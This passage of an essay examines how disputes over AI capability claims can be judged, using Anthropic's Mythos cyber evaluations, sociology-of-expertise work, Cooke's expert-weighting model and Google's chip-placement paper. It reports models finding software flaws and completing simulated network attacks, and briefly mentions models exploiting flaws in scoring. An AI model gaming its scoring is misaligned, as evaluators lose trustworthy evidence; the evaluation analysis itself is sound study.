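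AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, argued that much cheaper models could recognise the flaws Anthropic had presented. It tested eight of them on two examples from the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, and one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw. But AISLE had given the models the relevant pieces of code along with hints, while Anthropic had given Mythos a whole program and asked it, in effect, to find a vulnerability. Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, gave leading older models the right files without the hints, and none of them found either flaw. The second line of a claim sheet would have shown that AISLE and Anthropic had tested different tasks.

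Users also differed in how much they stood to gain from Anthropic's Mythos model. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes an unnamed researcher with early access who said that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle. The same researcher said Mythos found more with a weaker prompt than earlier models did, so a specialist who could already write elaborate prompts would gain less from it than someone who could not. Isaac Evans, Semgrep's chief executive, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the public response went beyond the evidence, and he blamed a communication gap between practitioners and policymakers.

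The most useful contribution to the dispute was *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It began by separating the two parts of Anthropic's claim that were joined by "and".

For exploit development, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend to the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Many of the scores came from the developers' own documents, which is a weakness, but the index also included the UK AI Security Institute's tests and several public benchmarks.

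Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. First, some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy saved before its release), which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while others had used the stronger version that partners received on April 7. Second, several of the benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the best models already scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show which was better. On ExploitBench, a newer and harder test built on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Mythos Preview gained full control in at least 16 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two.

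A government result changed with the version of the model tested. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first findings of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, and in 3 of 10 attempts it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no earlier model had done. It could not complete another simulation, called Cooling Tower, but the April version, which AISI tested later, did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone who read only the first post could have quoted the institute accurately and still been wrong about the model that Anthropic's partners were using.

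AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and noted that results were still improving at the cap, so its scores apply only to that budget. It also warned that the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results did not show that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Vulnerability discovery was harder to judge. Epoch AI found that records of serious vulnerabilities across 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times as high, in May. But Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If finds rise in proportion to spending, spending 3.6 times as much on an older model would have produced the same increase. If the easy flaws run out, so that doubling the finds takes four times the money,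 it would have taken about 13 times as much. Without the 2025 spending figures, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from a better model.

Reports from users have the same problem. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 bugs when it usually finds 5 to 10 a month, but the company was using OpenAI's models alongside Anthropic's. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding bugs, but that earlier models were too. It thought the new model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves reviewers' time.

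Two claim sheets written in April might have looked like this. The thresholds are invented.

| Line | Exploit development | Vulnerability discovery |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version that partners received on April 7 | The same |
| Task | Turn a known flaw into a working attack in a test environment | Find unknown flaws in a whole program, without hints |
| User | Automated test with no human help | A maintainer who is not a security specialist |
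| Baseline | The trend since early 2025 | The best earlier model, with the same scanning tools |
| Budget | The same token limit for every model | The same spending for both models |
| Success threshold | Ahead of the trend, with 90% confidence | Twice as many flaws across 20 programs, as confirmed by maintainers |
| Evidence by June | Passed: 7 months ahead (3 to 13) | No test at equal spending |

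The outcome depends on the threshold as well as the measurement. If the two sides had written "at least six months ahead" for exploit development, the same result would have been a probable pass, because the interval's lower end is three months.

For discovery, the two sides would still have had to write down what they would conclude from each result. Someone on Anthropic's side might accept that the word "leap" was wrong for discovery if the older model found as many flaws for the same money, with no more false alarms. A sceptic might accept that the launch claim was right if Mythos Preview found twice as many, but say that whether to restrict the model was a separate question. Epoch AI thought a result in between was likely, with similar numbers of real flaws and less time wasted on false ones. Both sides could call that a practical advance, leaving little to argue about except the word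 "leap".

### Why curl and radare2 got such different results

Critics of Mythos often cited curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, reported in May that Mythos had found one low-severity vulnerability in it. He saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the AI tools that had scanned curl before, and he dismissed the excitement as a marketing stunt.

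Six months later a different maintainer had the opposite experience. The pseudonymous pancake (2026) maintains radare2, a program for taking apart and analysing other software. In *Myths in R2Land*, he describes applying for a free scanning service that Anthropic had opened to open-source projects in October. Two weeks later he received 372 reports. He could test every one and spotted no false positives (reports of flaws that did not exist).

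Both results can be true because the number of flaws a tool reports depends on how many the program has. Suppose a tool catches 40% of the flaws in any program. It will find about one in a program with 3 flaws left, and 372 in a program with 930. curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and several AI tools had already scanned it. radare2 has more than a million lines of code, and one person maintains most of it as a hobby.

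The same reasoning explains much of the difference in false alarms. Epoch AI counts four false positives at curl beside the one real vulnerability, a rate of 80%. Four false alarms among radare2's reports would have been about 1%. curl's maintainers remarked that there were few false positives, which makes sense if they meant the number, not the rate. The count also depends on whether a trivial bug is a hit, which anyone writing a sheet would have to specify. Axios describes one of curl's leftover reports as a real issue that the project considered insignificant.

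The scans also differed in other ways. The radare2 scan came months later, and pancake calls the model only "Mythos", so it may have been the stronger Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. He credits much of the result to Anthropic's private harness, the software around the model, which ran his program and checked each finding before reporting it. He had also used another AI model to write a detailed prompt. He had already fixed everything that OpenAI's competing scanner found early in the year, so the newer scan added something, but he could not tell how much of that came from the model.

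However, a small number of remaining flaws probably doesn't fully explain the curl result. AISLE says that it scanned curl after Stenberg's team had fixed what Mythos found, and that it found six more flaws serious enough to receive official vulnerability numbers. If all six were in the code that Mythos scanned, Mythos caught one of at least seven. AISLE has a product to sell, but the curl project accepted the flaws, so the evidence does not depend on the company's word. It suggests that Stenberg had good grounds for doubting a leap in discovery on well-tested code. It does not count against the separate claim about exploits, because a scan for new flaws doesn't test that claim.

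For maintainers, finding a real flaw is also only the start of the work. With help from several AI models, pancake fixed about 200 in four days, but Anthropic's suggested repairs often dealt with a symptom and left the cause in place. If a company claims that its AI secures software, the threshold on the sheet should be the number of flaws fixed correctly. The radare2 result would look less impressive by that measure.

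### Who controls the access

Using a claim sheet assumes that both sides can bargain. But outside evaluators need the developer's permission to use a new model, and developers often set the scope of the tests, as earlier sections noted. *Trading Zones and Interactional Expertise* (2007), by Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman, is useful here because it sorts trading zones by whether the groups take part freely and whether they end up as one culture.

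| | The groups stay distinct | The groups become one culture |
|---|---|---|
| They take part freely | "Fractionated": boundary objects or people fluent in both fields connect them | "Inter-language": they create a new field, such as biochemistry |
| One group coerces the other | "Enforced": one side does what the other demands, as galley slaves did | "Subversive": one side's language takes over |

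Evaluators can refuse a test or publish an unwelcome result, so they are clearly not coerced. Developers also want their help, because an outside test is more believable than a company's own. But a trading zone can gradually become coercive. Galison grants that it stops being a trading zone when one group becomes so powerful that the other contributes nothing. Short of that, he suggests looking at what each side contributes. Radio engineers had far less prestige than theoretical physicists, yet Schwinger used their habit of ignoring everything except inputs and outputs in his later, prize-winning work on quantum theory.

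The claim sheet can be used to check, line by line, who decides or supplies what. If a developer chooses the version, task, budget and threshold, and the evaluator only runs the test, the evaluator is working in something close to an enforced zone, even if relations are friendly. AISI had more control than that with Mythos Preview, because it built the simulations and wrote its own caveats. It could not control the system line, since only Anthropic could supply the model, and the confusion arose over that line. An evaluator could reasonably agree to run a test only if the developer names the version and says whether customers will get the same one.

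Maintainers have less say. pancake could check all 372 reports, but they came from a private scanner, and he could not know what it had cost to run or how many flaws it had missed. He could therefore fill in the success line but not the budget. A developer can also hold back evidence after the sheet is complete, which is a problem for whoever writes the verdict.

### Cooperation and being right

A serious objection to using trading zones here is that the concept describes how people cooperate without deciding who is right, whereas in a dispute someone wants to know who is right. Galison concedes that nothing in this kind of local coordination guarantees progress towards the truth. The Colombian shopkeeper and his customer trade without ever finding out whether a peso can be blessed. Likewise, Anthropic and the maintainer of radare2 successfully traded bug reports for bug fixes without having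 to decide whether the April warnings were exaggerated.

Sometimes people only need to cooperate. Galison mentions a study of water disputes in California and Florida, in which regulators, farmers, tribes and environmentalists with irreconcilable values still agreed on a limited set of recommendations. A conference paper from August 2026, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, describes AI safety as a trading zone between universities, companies, non-profits and governments, and argues that its ambiguities are productive. Those ambiguities may well help such different groups work together, but they don't help someone trying to learn whether Mythos Preview finds more flaws than the model before it.

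On the claim sheet, each side writes down what it would conclude from each possible result, a commitment that ordinary trade leaves out. A result can then count against one side, as the curve count did against the mathematicians. Either side can still reject a result by saying that the test went wrong. They should not rule this out, because Einstein did it and turned out to be right. But they can ask each other beforehand what would make them distrust the test. For Mythos Preview, a wrong checkpoint and a saturated benchmark would both have belonged on that list.

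Someone may also refuse to fill in the sheet because a vague claim suits them. A company benefits when people take praise for one skill as praise for another, and a critic who says "hype" does not have to say which half of the claim is false. A refusal does not show whether the claim is true, but readers can fairly give less weight to an assertion if the person making it will not say what would count against it.

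Some of the disagreement over Mythos is about who should make decisions, not about capability. Schneier and Lie accepted that Anthropic seemed to be trying to act responsibly, but they objected to a private company deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They would have objected even if every benchmark had confirmed Anthropic's claims.

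## Choosing who may judge

Once both sides have filled in a claim sheet, somebody still has to judge whether the result met the threshold. In the dispute over Mythos, Anthropic's engineers knew the model, maintainers such as Stenberg knew the software, and many commenters had worked with neither. Sociologists of science have argued for more than twenty years about who should have a say in such disputes.

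### Credentials and experience

Harry Collins, who had followed the laser builders, took up the question with his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They start from the problem that historians can see who the real experts in a controversy were once it is over, but a government has to choose its advisers while the argument is still going on. The government therefore needs a way to recognise expertise that doesn't depend on knowing who is right.

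Collins and Evans describe two earlier attitudes. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientific training gave people authority in their own field and often in other fields too. From the 1970s, sociologists, including Collins, showed that social factors help to settle scientific controversies and that people without credentials sometimes know things the scientists don't. These findings weakened the case for leaving decisions to scientists but did not show who should be left out. Collins and Evans propose drawing the line at relevant experience, with or without a certificate. Under this proposal, scientists outside their own specialism have no more standing than anyone else.

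By that rule, Geoffrey Hinton was an expert in 2016 on whether software would learn to read scans, but a layman on how many radiologists hospitals would need.

Collins and Evans distinguish several kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's language and judgments without the ability to do its practical work. Peer reviewers often rely on it to assess experiments they could not carry out themselves. Referred expertise comes from having worked in a different field. The managers of a large physics project may never have built the kind of detector they are paying for, but they know from their own research what building something new involves.

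The rule can also limit who may judge. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board drove a train at high speed into a flask used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. Other specialists pointed out that the organisers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and the rails beyond the point of impact, and that either could have made the crash worse if left in place. Viewers had no way of knowing that these details mattered. People who watch an AI company's launch demonstration without knowing the work being demonstrated are in much the same position.

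### Sheep farmers and AIDS activists

Collins and Evans rely heavily on a case that the sociologist Brian Wynne had studied in Cumbria, in the north of England. In 1986 rain carried fallout from the Chernobyl disaster onto the hills there, and the government restricted sales of sheep. Its scientists expected the contamination to clear within weeks. They based this on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, but plants in the acid peat of the hills went on absorbing it for years. The scientists also penned sheep on plots treated with a clay mineral to see whether it would help. Farmers warned them that hill sheep do badly in pens, and the scientists later dropped the experiment for much the same reason.

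Collins and Evans argue that Wynne's farmers were a small group of specialists without certificates, although Wynne's readers often took them as proof that the public has expertise. The farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep, and the government scientists needed enough interactional expertise in farming to make use of it. Two groups can combine what they know as long as one of them learns the other's language. If neither has, Collins and Evans recommend that someone fluent in both represent the group that cannot get a hearing.

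In Collins and Evans's other main case, the activists learned the scientists' language themselves. The sociologist Steven Epstein's 1996 book *Impure Science* follows American AIDS activists who wanted changes to the trials of new drugs and taught themselves virology and statistics. They also knew things that the doctors running the trials did not, for example that some patients shared pills or secretly took other drugs because they feared getting a placebo. By the early 1990s activists sat on committees of the government's AIDS trials network. Collins and Evans note a possible objection, that scientists let the activists in only after they had begun to talk, and perhaps think, like scientists.

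Both stories are told with hindsight. Experience is a good reason to hear someone, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right. A rule based on experience would have given the farmers a seat before anyone knew they were right about the pens, but it would also have given one to equally experienced people who were wrong.

### The imitation game

Anyone can claim to be fluent in a field, so it helps to have a test. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes one he took after years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. A physicist in the field set seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, without names, and tried to pick out Collins. Seven said they could not tell, and two thought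 Collins was the physicist.

The test conditions helped Collins. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) acknowledges that the organisers banned mathematical and personal questions, edited out signs of style and had the judges focus on the substance of the answers. Collins could not do the calculations or help build a detector, and the test did not require him to. It showed that one person could talk about the physics as a physicist would.

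In 2015 he tried a harder version, with eight new questions, more people answering and several groups of markers. Each answer earned between one and four points, so the maximum was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
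| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, yet the specialists scored them only slightly above the social scientists. A machine learning professor who has never tested a language model, or a biologist who has never grown a virus, may be just as far from a panel's subject. The last column shows that markers who did not know the field gave everybody about the same score, so ministers and journalists in the same position cannot choose judges by how expert they sound.

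Fluency in a field also goes out of date. When Collins marked the other answers, he thought the physicists had misunderstood why one might build a detector underground. He checked and found that his explanation had been accepted ten years earlier, but the physicists had since changed their minds. AI models change much faster than gravitational-wave detectors, so someone who last tested a model two years ago will probably find that some of their knowledge is out of date too.

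Collins had also lost track of whom to take seriously. In 1996 he asked physicists about a new paper by Joseph Weber, who had long claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and found that nobody else had read it. The paper looked respectable, and years later it still passed a preprint server's automatic screening, but physicists no longer trusted Weber. A panel benefits from a member who knows whom the field trusts. But people also use this knowledge to ignore outsiders, so the panel should ask for the reasons behind a bad reputation.

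Written questions are now a poor test of fluency, because candidates can ask a chatbot. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) reports that experts scored ChatGPT's answers to several basic questions about gravitational waves between 6 and 9 out of ten. Fluency is harder to fake in a live argument. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, about whether its planned detectors would work. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise enough, and the full-size machine only had to do the same at a hundred times the length.

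Collins wrote up the exchange and challenged his readers to work out the reply before reading on. His own reply was to ask whether the prototype had recycled its laser light to increase its power, as the large machine would. It had not, so the large machine's set-up might bring new noise. Barish agreed, but thought this would be a hard engineering problem, not a fundamental obstacle.

The organisers of an AI panel could examine candidates in the same way. They might tell a candidate for a security panel that because a model has taken over a simulated company network, it can take over a real one. Someone fluent in the field will ask whether the simulation had any defenders. The examiner can then reply that many real companies have nobody watching their networks either, and see how the candidate responds.

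### Whether talk is enough

Collins and Evans conjecture that an outsider who is fluent in a field's language can do as well as a practitioner on any test that uses only language. Their evidence includes imitation games in which blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people rarely hear blind people talk.

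This matters for disputes about tacit knowledge, in which laboratory scientists may say that only people who have worked at the bench can judge what a novice could do there. Collins and Evans agree that nobody learns to do laboratory work by talking about it, but they claim that a person can learn to judge it that way. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more practical involvement understood the work better. Collins and Evans reply that such people also spend more time talking with practitioners, which could explain the result. They call their view a bold conjecture, and it would be rash to rely on it to justify a biology panel with nobody who has done the experiments.

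### Who sets the question

Wynne (2003) and Sheila Jasanoff (2003), a scholar of science and politics, replied to the Third Wave paper in the journal that had published it. Wynne's *Seasick on the Third Wave?* and Jasanoff's *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* both objected that Collins and Evans ask who is qualified to answer a technical question without asking who chose the question. That choice is political, and it largely determines who counts as an expert.

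Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, says that his critics mistook his argument for one about how much farmers know. His complaint was that officials treat all public worries about a new technology as worries about risk. People who still object after hearing the risk estimates then seem not to understand the science, when they may be worried about something else, such as having to depend on an institution they don't trust. Jasanoff, in *Technologies of Humility*, asks governments to examine how they have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, and who gains or loses.

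In *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, Kahn and Kohli (2024) describe how Togo's government used mobile phone records and machine learning to choose who would receive pandemic aid. Privacy specialists worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could re-identify people in the data, while villagers worried about what their spouses and neighbours might find out. A panel made up only of specialists could have resolved its own concerns without learning about the villagers'.

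In *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003), Collins and Evans answered their critics using a distinction from their original paper between the political and technical phases of a decision. Anyone with a stake may take part in the political phase, by voting or sending a lawyer. Only people with relevant expertise should contribute to the technical phase, and they have to do so in person because nobody can exercise a skill on someone else's behalf. Collins and Evans imagine London financiers buying the Cumbrian farms just before the Chernobyl explosion and keeping the farmers on as managers. The financiers would acquire the owners' rights, but the farmers would still be the ones who knew about sheep.

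Wynne answers that the two phases shape each other in practice and that officials then present the mixture to the public as pure science. Collins and Evans later made a partial concession in *Expertise revisited II*, where they call the skills a decision requires "target expertise" and accept that these can differ depending on how people see the problem.

I find that a claim sheet makes the distinction easier to keep, but only after someone has written the sheet. A government might ask whether a chatbot helps complete novices do laboratory work, or whether it helps trained graduate students do it faster. These questions need different trials and different experts, and a panel that meets after the government has chosen one cannot correct the choice. The people affected by the decision should therefore see the sheet while they can still change it.

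### Seats on an AI panel

Machine learning researchers regularly use experts but often don't say who they are. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications with terms such as "domain expert" in their titles. They found no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or a non-expert in 51 of them, and could not infer a definition in 29. In one publication, the "experts in biology" who evaluated the system were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Experts most often supplied data or explained facts, and helped decide what the system should do in only four cases. Díaz and Smith searched only titles, so the figures may not hold for machine learning as a whole. Still, readers need to know who the experts were to judge a claim that a model "beat experts".

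Selecting judges by formal qualifications can also exclude people with relevant knowledge. Díaz and Smith describe a project to identify Twitter posts that might predict violence, in which community members noticed references to gang activity that graduate students in social work had missed.

The lines of a claim sheet suggest which seats a panel needs.

| What the panel has to judge | Expertise the seat needs | Evidence that a candidate has it |
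|---|---|---|
| Whether the testers got the system's best performance | Contributory, in machine learning | Has recently tested models of the same generation |
| Whether the task resembles the real work | Contributory, in the domain | Has recently done that work, not only managed it |
| Whether the numbers support the conclusion | Contributory, in statistics or trial design | Has run and analysed similar studies |
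| Whether the two sides mean the same thing | Interactional, in both fields | Passes a live test set by each field |

It is easy to choose the wrong domain expert. A virologist who grows viruses can say whether a novice would get stuck at a certain step, but may know nothing about how attackers plan. Someone who studies terrorism may have the opposite problem. If the claim covers both subjects, one biosecurity expert is probably not enough.

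Scientists have invited stage magicians to help examine claims about the paranormal and homeopathy, because magicians know how people cheat. Collins and Evans think this can be a sensible use of uncertified expertise, provided the scientists do not leave the whole decision to the magicians. An AI panel might similarly want someone who has caught models exploiting a flaw in the scoring, or found test answers in training data, whether or not that person has a degree.

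Collins and Evans think the translator needs both fluency in the two fields and the separate skill of explaining one group to another, as a journalist or teacher does. People who have changed fields are obvious candidates. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave community, learned its language and acted as emissaries from their old field. A biologist who now designs AI evaluations could do the same, at least until her laboratory knowledge goes out of date.

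Practitioners may need preparation before they can contribute. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues spent twelve weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching specialists struggled to write criteria for judging its answers because they knew little about AI. Organisers can also ask the wrong questions. In their first interviews in Togo, Kahn and Kohli asked villagers to imagine uses for phone data, and many responded with blank stares. When the researchers asked instead how people would feel if their spouse or the village saw their data, they had plenty to say. Similarly, a software maintainer with little to offer on how to prompt a model could still have a lot to say about whether its bug reports are worth reading.

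### Weighting experts by their record

Qualified judges will still disagree. A panel can weight their opinions equally or give more weight to people who have shown that they judge well. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a way to assign these weights in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Risk analysts call it the classical model, and it works for questions with numerical answers.

The organisers first ask each expert a set of seed questions from the same field as the disputed question. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Over 20 questions, an expert whose probabilities are right should see about 1 true answer fall below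 her low value, 9 between low and middle, 9 between middle and high, and 1 above high.

The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit this pattern. If n is the actual count in each interval and e the expected count, the mismatch is D = 2 × Σ n ln(n/e), where an empty interval adds nothing. The score is the probability that an expert with the right probabilities would get a mismatch of at least D by chance. This probability comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

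The information score is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. For each question, let w be the share of all plausible values that falls in each of the expert's four intervals, and let p be the probability she gave that interval (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). Her score for the question is Σ p ln(p/w), and the model averages this over the questions. An expert who treats every plausible value as equally likely scores zero. The model then multiplies each expert's calibration and information scores to get a weight, drops anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff, and scales the remaining weights to add up to 100%.

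Suppose three experts disagree about how many of the next 100 flaws an AI system reports will be real. They have also answered 20 seed questions about earlier scans, giving ranges about as wide as their ranges here. The cutoff is 0.05.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high values for the disputed question | 30, 45, 60 | 80, 85, 90 | 30, 55, 80 |
| Where the 20 true answers fell | 1, 8, 9, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0, 10, 10, 0 |
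| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.006 | 0.24 |
| Information score | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.37 |
| Weight | 88% | 0% | 12% |

B sounds the most certain, but 8 of the 20 true answers fell outside B's ranges, when only about 2 should have. That gives a mismatch of 12.4, so the model excludes B. C's ranges contained every true answer, which also lowers C's score, because ranges that should miss one time in ten and never do are too wide. A and C are weighted by the product of their two scores, which is 0.66 for A and 0.09 for C. The model then combines their probabilities, giving a middle estimate of about 46 real flaws. Equal weights for all three experts would have given about 58.

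B would have received less than 2% even without the cutoff. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, while information scores usually differ by much less, so confidence cannot make up for a bad record. The scores are also sensitive to luck. With 20 questions, one true answer is expected to fall below an expert's range and one above it. An expert with the ideal pattern scores 1.00, but one with three below and two above can score 0.27.

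Researchers have disagreed about whether the weights help on new questions. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen reported that the weights had no clear advantage over equal weights on questions left out of the scoring. But Abigail Colson and Cooke found an advantage in a larger test in 2017.

For AI, the main difficulty is finding good seed questions. Virology trivia would show who knows virology, but the panel needs to know who can predict what people will do with a model. Test results not yet published would be a better source of questions. This method also admits people whom a list of credentials would exclude, such as forecasters, who have already beaten virologists at predicting the result of a laboratory trial.

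### Judges with something to gain

Cooke's scores offer little protection against bias. An expert with a stake in the verdict can answer the seed questions honestly, earn a high weight and then slant her answer to the question in dispute.

Developers' staff often own shares in the company, outside evaluators want to keep their access, and researchers may hope for a grant or a job. It is not always obvious which verdict these interests favour. A finding that a model is very capable helps its developer sell it, but hurts the developer if the government responds with restrictions. A charity that raises money to study AI risk has a reason to find the risk large.

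Vendors and practitioners also have stakes, as the disputes over ransomware and Mythos showed. A profession can lose work and standing if a panel decides that software can do the same job. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran draw on earlier research to warn that experts may withhold or obscure what they know if they think developers are turning it into software that could replace them. Some of the teaching specialists whom Szymanski and colleagues observed also worried that their knowledge might end up in training data. If practitioners write the test for an AI system, the organisers should consider whether those practitioners have a reason to make it unfairly hard or to withhold their best questions.

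A person's job can be a poor guide to their interests. Wynne interviewed a Cumbrian farmer whose neighbours suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant of causing part of the contamination. The farmer had reasons not to blame the plant, since his brother worked there and the local economy depended on it. It is more useful to ask each candidate what money, access, reputation or future work they would gain or lose under each possible verdict.

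Disclosing a judge's conflicts of interest is not enough to prevent bias. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

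Excluding everyone with a stake in the outcome would often leave a panel without contributory expertise, since the people who know a new model best usually work for the company that made it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, lets experts with a serious conflict of interest attend its meetings as "invited specialists". They can answer questions, but they do not draft the evaluation or take part in the final decision. An AI panel could give the same role to a developer's engineers and a rival vendor's analysts.

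Giving each side one voting seat would probably produce a deadlock, and the voters' opposite biases would cancel out only if they were equally strong. The sides could instead nominate people from each other's field, with the machine learning researchers naming virologists they trust and the virologists naming machine learning researchers. Each side would then have a reason to look for someone competent who is willing to disagree with colleagues in their own field.

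## Journal review and its limits: Google's chip-placement paper

Journal review already puts many scientific claims before a small panel of judges. In 2021 Nature published a peer-reviewed paper in which Google researchers said AI could take over part of a chip designer's job. Chip designers soon challenged it, and by the end of 2025 no process had produced an answer both sides accepted.

### What the paper claimed

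Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. Each block contains some large components called macros, which are mostly memory, and a great many tiny logic gates called standard cells. Badly placed macros lead to long wires, wasted power and late signals. According to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), engineers spend months choosing the positions. They try a layout, wait up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate it, and try again.

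The Google team gave the job to a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from a score by trial and error. The agent puts macros onto a grid one at a time, a simpler program roughly positions the standard cells, and the agent then gets its score. The commercial software is too slow to score every attempt, so the agent learns from a quick estimate, the proxy cost, which it tries to make as small as possible:

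proxy cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion is how crowded the wiring is, density is how tightly packed the components are, and λ and γ set how much each counts.

The agent first trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks, a stage called pre-training, and then spent up to six hours on each new block. The team claimed that the resulting layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

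The main evidence came from five blocks of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. The team compared its layouts with those of Google's engineers and those of RePlAce, an academic placement program. It measured wire length, power and timing, meaning how late signals arrived. By number of wins, the results in the paper's figures are mixed.

| Measure | Blocks (of 5) where Google's method beat the engineers | Blocks (of 5) where it beat RePlAce |
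|---|---|---|
| Worst timing miss | 5 | 5 |
| Total of all timing misses | 2 | 4 |
| Power | 3 | 2, with 1 tie |
| Wire length | 3 | 2 |

The method won consistently only on the worst timing miss, which is a noisy measure. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) later ran Google's released code 18 times on one design for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. The standard deviation was about 5% of the average for wire length and 28% for the worst timing miss. If the two methods were equally good, Google's would win on all five blocks only once in 32 tries, so its advantage on these blocks was probably real. Readers could not see how it did on other TPU blocks.

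### Dissent inside Google

The paper also compared the agent with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with any layout and repeatedly makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the changes that help and some that hurt, though fewer of these as time goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor layout early.

A second team at Google, including the researcher Satrajit Chatterjee, thought the paper had used a weak version of annealing. The team added more kinds of move and wrote a manuscript reporting that annealing then beat the agent. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) describes what followed, with excerpts from a court ruling. Chatterjee raised concerns in October 2020, and Google gave him a written warning in April 2021 and fired him in March 2022. He sued under California's whistleblower law.

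Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) give Google's side in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They write that a Google committee reviewed the manuscript and decided that its experiments did not support its conclusions. They also write that another Google team had reproduced the *Nature* results, and they quote a company investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee suspected fraud but said he had no evidence of it.

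In August 2023 the judge let Chatterjee's lawsuit go ahead. A verdict would be unlikely to settle whether the agent beats annealing, because California law protects employees who had reasonable cause to think they were reporting wrongdoing, even if they were mistaken.

### The experimenter's regress

In January 2022 Google released code for its method as Circuit Training. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, made the main outside attempt to test it. Kahng had reviewed the paper for Nature and written a commentary for the same issue, in which he said the results "can indeed seem magical", as Communications of the ACM (2023) reported. He had also helped create RePlAce, so he had a reason to want Google's method to lose, but he had already praised it in public.

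Google had released two parts of the method only as compiled programs without source code, so Kahng's group worked out what they did and rewrote them. It then tested the method on three open chip designs, each in two manufacturing technologies. Annealing used less wire than Google's method in five of the six cases, while Google's method had smaller total timing misses in four. Human engineers did better than Google's method on the two larger designs. For one of these, the BlackParrot processor, Google's method used 36.8 metres of wire in the older technology, compared with 30.9 for annealing and 25.9 for an engineer.

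Goldie and colleagues replied that the group had not run their method. They said it had skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. They also said it had stopped training too early and had used fewer computing resources than Google, with 26 programs gathering the agent's experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. Its designs used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres. On one public processor block, the Nature team's agent had needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the result it reached in six hours with pre-training.

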